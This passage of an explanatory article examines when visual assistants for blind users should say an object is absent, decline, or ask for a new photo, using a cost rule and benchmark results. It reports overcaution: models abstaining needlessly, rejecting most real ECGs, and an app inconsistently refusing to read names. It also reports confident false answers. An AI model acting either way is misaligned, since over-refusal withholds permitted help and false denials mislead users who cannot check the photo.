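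Suppose that missing the keys is five times as bad as taking another photo, so M = 5 and A = 1. The threshold is then 20%. Now suppose the user asks whether Monday's tablet is still in her pill organizer. If the assistant wrongly says "no", she will think she has already taken it and miss a dose. If that is 100 times as bad as taking another photo, the threshold is 1%.

The table applies the rule to the two chances from the first keys example.

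| Photo | Chance that the object is there after a failed search | Cost of "no", keys | Cost of "no", medication | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 9% | 0.45 | 9 | 1 |
| Blurred edge | 41% | 2.05 | 41 | 1 |

The assistant should say "no" only about keys in a sharp photo. In the other three cases it should ask.

Participants in the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues used the app to identify medicines and confirm doses. When they asked about text or graphics, 34.6% of the replies contained something false, and some errors were as subtle as giving 100 mg instead of 200 mg.

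The values of M and A in the table are invented, and the threshold changes with them. If a search takes 20 minutes, as in the earlier example, and a new photo takes one, the assistant should ask for another photo even after the sharp one. An assistant usually can't tell whether the user has a taxi waiting or is tidying up. The user knows M and A, while the assistant has better evidence about p. If the assistant tells her how good the view was, she can decide for herself whether to take another photo.

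The rule also makes several simplifying assumptions:

- The user believes a flat "no" and acts on it.
- A correct "no" costs nothing.
- The whole area she asked about is in the picture. If the photo shows only half the table, the chance that the keys are on the table is higher than the chance that they are in the photo.
- Another photo always settles the question.

The last assumption is the least realistic. If a new photo reveals an object that is there only with probability d, asking costs A + p(1 − d)M, because the assistant may still miss the object and say "no". A flat "no" is then better if

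p < A / (dM).

| Chance that a new photo reveals the object | Threshold for keys | Threshold for medication |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 1% |
| 90% | 22% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 40% | 2% |
| 30% | 67% | 3.3% |

For keys at the blurred edge, where p is 41%, a good second photo is well worth taking. But if the user takes another photo that is just as blurred, d is only 30%, and asking leads to an average loss of about 2.4, compared with 2.05 for a flat "no". Asking for another photo may therefore be worthless unless the assistant also tells her what to change.

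### What happens when the probability is wrong

The rule works only if the assistant's estimate of p is about right. The assistant in the earlier calibration example stated 80% confidence in every answer, but 36% of its "no" answers were wrong. By its own estimate, p is 20%, exactly the threshold for keys, so saying "no" and asking would seem equally good. At the actual error rate, the average penalty is 1.8 for saying "no" and 1 for asking.

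Overestimating p wastes the user's time. If the assistant puts p at 25% for sharp photos when the true figure is 9%, it will ask for another photo every time. Over 100 questions about keys, this raises the total penalty from 45 to 100.

With medication, small errors in p matter much more. Suppose the assistant estimates a 0.5% probability that a tablet is there, but the true figure is 5%. It says "no" at an average loss of 5, when the loss from asking would have been 1. Checking such estimates also takes a lot of data. A tester would need about 300 correct denials in a row to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such denials are wrong. Token probability and stated confidence can both stay high in very dark photos, so an assistant that relied on them would underestimate p where the risk of a miss is greatest.

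### Declining too often: the VB benchmark

*VB* (Tripathi, 2026) tested whether nine models can judge what is visible in a photo. Each question presents a claim, such as that a laundry basket is visible. The model answers that the claim is visibly true or visibly false, or it abstains. It also states its confidence and, where something limits the view, picks a reason such as occlusion, framing, or poor light and distance.

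The test has 100 scenes. For each, Tripathi took two photos that differ in one physical detail, such as whether an object is just inside the frame, and wrote two versions of the question with opposite answers. Three of the four photo-question combinations count toward the main score, which gives 300 questions per model. All 300 have a definite answer, so every abstention is unnecessary.

The table gives counts for four of the models, derived from the published percentages. The last two columns show the total penalty if each abstention counts as 1 point and each wrong answer counts as 5 or 100.

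| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Total cost, wrong answers at 5 | Total cost, wrong answers at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 189 | 33 | 78 | 243 | 3,378 |
| GPT-4o | 236 | 48 | 16 | 256 | 4,816 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 230 | 56 | 14 | 294 | 5,614 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 193 | 89 | 18 | 463 | 8,918 |

GPT-4o ranks first on VB's overall score, at 0.728, while GPT-5 scores 0.625. GPT-5 gave 47 fewer correct answers than GPT-4o and 15 fewer wrong ones, so by abstaining more often it lost about three correct answers for each error it avoided. That trade is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is more than about four times as bad as an abstention.

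The scoring gives models little reason to abstain. A correct answer earns the model's stated confidence, a wrong one earns nothing, and an abstention earns 0.25. If a model has a chance q of being right and states q as its confidence, its expected score for answering is q². With only two possible answers, the better guess has a q of at least one half, so q² is at least 0.25. A well-calibrated model therefore never gains by abstaining, much as in the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticize.

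VB also comes close to measuring false denials. When a model had correctly rejected a claim about a scene's first photo, Tripathi checked whether the model accepted the same claim about the second photo, where it was true. GPT-4o did so in 80% of cases, GPT-5 in 79%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 66% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 57%. The remaining cases include false denials, but also abstentions and mistakes about where people are looking, so they give only an upper limit on the rate of false denials.

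Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers tended to be more accurate when it stated higher confidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro's tended to be slightly less accurate when it did so, and a rule based on its stated confidence would therefore trigger requests for new photos in the wrong cases.

### Telling a model that it may decline

Developers can also instruct a model to decline when the picture is unclear. Wang and Nalisnick (2025), in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, tried this with six models. They added noise, blur or other damage at several strengths to 1,000 photos, then asked the models to sort them into ten categories, such as dog or automobile. They repeated the test with an extra sentence telling the model to answer "unknown" if it found an image ambiguous.

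Without that sentence, accuracy fell as the damage increased. When it was included, the models declined to answer for more of the badly damaged photos and were much more accurate on the rest. They had evidently detected the damage before but often guessed anyway, as the models in TRAPSBench did until their instructions allowed "I don't know".

The same approach can also make a model decline nearly everything. In a second experiment, Wang and Nalisnick mixed suitable images with ones that fit none of the categories. One set had 1,800 suitable everyday photos and 1,200 unsuitable ones. The other had 1,000 electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and 500 images of random lines. The share of suitable images rejected in each set can be calculated from the published precision and recall.

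| Model | Unsuitable photos rejected | Suitable photos rejected | Random lines rejected | Real ECGs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 2% | 100% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 99% | 2% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 97% | 1% | 97% | 5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 76% | 2% | 99% | 0.1% |

GPT-4o-mini handled the everyday photos almost perfectly but rejected about nine out of ten real ECGs. It also rejected the random lines, so a test that used only those would have shown no errors. Developers who tell an assistant to decline when a photo is inadequate therefore also need to test it on photos that are good enough to answer from.

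The instruction barely helped with a third kind of image, 5,000 pictures of galaxies. The models made more mistakes on galaxies that human volunteers had disagreed about, but they didn't decline those pictures more effectively. To see why, Wang and Nalisnick had a model describe each image 20 times and measured how much the descriptions differed:

diversity = 1 − average similarity between pairs of descriptions.

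For ordinary photos, diversity rose with the damage and was higher for images the model later declined. For galaxies, it stayed flat however ambiguous the picture was, which suggests that the models didn't detect the ambiguity.

None of these tasks involves judging whether an object is present. Keys that appear only as a speck may be more like the galaxies than the noisy photos. If so, telling the assistant to decline when unsure would have little effect.

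### Training a model to decline

Kim, Jang and Kim (2026), in *Knowing What Not to Answer*, tested models on questions about details that were impossible to determine because of blur, lighting, angle or an obstruction, such as an illegible brand name on a jar. A model passed if it explained that the detail couldn't be determined. The table shows the results under normal conditions, with instructions about when to express uncertainty, and after special training, which only the two small models received.

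| Model | No extra instructions | With instructions | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58% | 67% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 75% | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80% | 93% | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 32% | 55% | 87% |
| InternVL3-2B | 27% | 24% | 88% |

Instructions helped the larger models but not InternVL3-2B, the smallest. Training helped both small models a lot, but they stayed useful only when the training examples were carefully mixed. When every training question contained something the model should decline, correct or reject, InternVL3-2B's accuracy on fully answerable questions fell from 77% to 38%. Including some fully answerable questions in training raised it to 60%, and a further round of training that rewarded good answers raised it to 70%, still 7 points below the original.

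People also ask about several things at once, such as what is on the table and whether the keys are there. Kim and colleagues gave the models mixed questions, where the right reply answers one part and declines the other. Without extra instructions, GPT-5 did this 48% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 39%. Even a trained model sometimes left out the part it could have answered. When asked about the shape of a spice jar and the brand on its label, one trained model correctly said the brand was illegible but didn't mention the shape.

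These questions are about details of visible objects. A model that can explain why it can't read a jar's label has already found the jar, so the results may not apply to objects that a model has missed.

### Tests built around blind users

*Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025) begins with a survey of 106 people with visual impairments, 87% of whom used AI as a visual assistant or would do so. Inaccurate answers were a major concern, and respondents often said they struggled to check what the AI told them. They also reported trouble with object recognition in poor light and cluttered scenes.

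The researchers used the answers to design five kinds of test for 12 openly available models, though Hildebrandt (2026) gives the number as 13 in *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*. One test uses videos recorded by blind and low-vision people and includes questions that can't be answered from the video. In one example, a user asks what is written on a parcel. The correct reply is that the video doesn't contain enough information, but the model answered "Amazon". Anders Søgaard, one of the researchers, told Hildebrandt that "the most difficult questions receive the most confident answers".

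In the tests, a model also abstained unnecessarily. Shown a photo of a book, it gave the correct title when asked in English, but when asked the same question in Greek, it replied that the question could not be answered. The photo hadn't changed, so asking for a better picture would have led the user to fix the wrong thing.

*Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (2024) counts any answer that fails to give the requested information as an abstention. One of its examples is "The title of this book is not visible in this image." If the title were visible, that answer would be a false denial but would still count as an abstention. Another example is GPT-4V's refusal to help with an expiration date. A high abstention rate can therefore combine honest doubt, false denials and refusals. To separate them, a tester would have to record whether each answer claims that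 something is absent, and then check the photo.

### Telling the user where to point the camera

A model that declines can also explain how to get a better picture. In *Right this way*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this with six options: leave the camera where it is, move it left, right, up or down, or conclude that moving it won't help. They took the photos and questions from VizWiz, the collection of photos taken by blind people. With 26 annotators, they found 291 cases where moving the camera could help and 230 where it probably couldn't. They added 300 questions that could already be answered from the photo.

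Training data for this task is scarce, so they created it automatically:

1. Take a photo whose question the model answers correctly and in which the location of the relevant object is known.
2. Cut off part of the object on one side.
3. Ask the question again.
4. If the model now fails, label the photo with the direction that would bring the missing part back. If it still succeeds, label it "leave it unchanged".

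For example, if cropping the left side of a carton makes the model misread the label, the correct advice is "left". To create cases where moving the camera wouldn't help, the researchers paired questions with unrelated photos.

The table shows how often the models chose the right direction when moving the camera could help, and their accuracy on all 821 questions.

| Model | Right direction, before → after training | All questions, before → after training |
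|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 4% → 45% | 31% → 47% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 10% → 44% | 42% → 58% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1% → 43% | 53% → 63% |
| GPT-4o, not trained | 19% | 60% |

Before training, the three open models rarely suggested moving the camera, and when the smaller two did, they often confused left with right. Training reduced such reversals, but the models still gave the wrong advice in more than half of the cases. If a wrong direction always wasted the photo, 43% accuracy would raise the threshold for keys to about 47%. Under the cost rule, a flat "no" would then be better than asking for another photo, even for the blurred edge. The assumption that the photo is always wasted is pessimistic, since a new photo may help even if the user moves the wrong way.

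All the models in the table date from 2024 or earlier. The method also covers only framing. Liu and colleagues leave focus, exposure and orientation for future work, along with advice to move diagonally, step back or move a specific distance.

False denials pose a further difficulty. The training photos show part of the object, so the model can infer where the rest must be, but an assistant that has missed the keys entirely has no such clue. It can still notice that the left side of the table is blurred or that the tabletop extends beyond the edge of the picture, and base its advice on that. To do this, it must assess the view of the place she asked about instead of looking only for the keys.

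### Advice that fits the object and the user

"Hold the camera steady" is useful only if the phone moved. It doesn't help if the keys are too small in the picture, under a newspaper or outside the frame. VB's reason codes offer a better starting point because each one points to a different remedy. An assistant could pair them with advice in this way:

| Problem | Advice for the keys question |
|---|---|
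| Something covers part of the table | "Lift the newspaper and try again." |
| Part of the table is out of frame | "Move the phone to the left." |
| The table is too far away | "Move closer to the table." |
| The room is too dark | "Turn on a light." |

The codes don't count toward VB's score, so a model can do well on the test while giving the wrong reason. The reason should count for an assistant that gives advice, because moving the phone won't help if the room is dark.

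Directions also have to make sense to someone who can't see the picture. Participants in the study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues wanted descriptions that started from their own position instead of the image frame. If the phone is turned sideways, the left edge of the picture may be the near or far edge of the table. An app could use the phone's motion sensors to correct for this. It could also refer to something she can feel, such as the mug. That works however she holds the phone.

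Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues call the nine behaviors they recommend the "visual assistant" skill, and they describe three ways to bring them into a product. Companies could train models on examples of these behaviors, including successful conversations between blind people and human assistants. App developers could describe them in the standing instructions that a model receives with every question. Users could adjust them in the settings, for instance by choosing different behavior for different kinds of task.

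Settings could also help with the cost rule. A user could ask for short answers when looking for household items and extra caution with medicines. The assistant would then have a rough idea of M without asking each time.

### Three replies about the keys

Suppose the photo shows the whole table. The middle and right are sharp, the area to the left of the mug is blurred, and the keys are there. The assistant hasn't found them. It could give any of these replies:

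| Reply | Words | True? | What she can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "No, there are no keys on the table." | 8 | No | Search another room |
| B. "I can't tell. Please hold the camera steady and take another photo." | 12 | Yes | Take a new photo, perhaps with the same result |
| C. "I see no keys, but the table to the left of the mug is blurred. Feel there, or move the phone left and take another photo." | 26 | Yes | Check one small area by hand, or take a better photo |

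Reply A is the shortest and the only false one. Reply B is honest but doesn't tell her that most of the table appears to be empty, so she might feel the whole table or take several more photos.

Reply C is three times as long as A, but she learns from the extra words where to look. In the earlier example with three searches, the blurred third accounted for about four fifths of the remaining chance that the keys were in the photo. Feeling that part of the table takes seconds and doesn't depend on the camera, so it may be easier for her than taking another photo.

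If she is in a hurry, the assistant could stop after the first sentence of C, which has 15 words. If the whole table were sharp in the picture, it could say "I see no keys, and the whole table is in view." That reply is almost as short as A and includes the reason she can probably rely on it.

Reply C is also risky, because a model can generate a statement about which areas were clear without having checked them. If the left side were sharp and the right side blurred, C would send her to the wrong end of the table. An app that searches a photo in crops could reduce this risk by recording which regions it examined and how sharp each one was, then basing the reply on that record. Researchers could then check these statements against the photo, as they check whether the keys are there.

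### What current apps offer

Guided Vision, the Gemini Live mode that Google launched in October 2026, gives live advice on positioning the camera. Google lists finding nearby objects as one of its uses. According to Digital Matters' *Guided Vision in Gemini Live* (2026), it tells users how to correct the view if they aim too high, too close or off to the side. Google's examples, which include "pan slowly to the right, tilt downward, or step back", go beyond the four directions in *Right this way*.

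Google developed the mode with Aira, a service that connects blind people with human assistants. Aira spent tens of thousands of hours interpreting data for the project, and more than 1,000 members of its testing network tried the model. These figures don't measure how often the mode gives correct advice or says a visible object is not there.

The versions of Be My AI that Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues studied offered little or no guidance on using the camera, and participants wanted the app to help them take the picture. The app that Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues modeled on Seeing AI declined inconsistently, refusing to read names or addresses for some participants but reading out salary information for others. A user who hears such a refusal may take another photo, even though the first photo did not cause it.

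Advice about the camera also doesn't tell users how far to trust an answer. An app could guide a user's camera to the table and still answer with a flat "no" about a corner it couldn't see clearly. A review in the journal *Biomedical Engineering Letters* found that major commercial visual aids don't attach a reliability cue to each output and can't interrupt other output to warn of a hazard, according to the news report *Review finds visual assistive tools lack safety prioritization and reliability cues* (2026).
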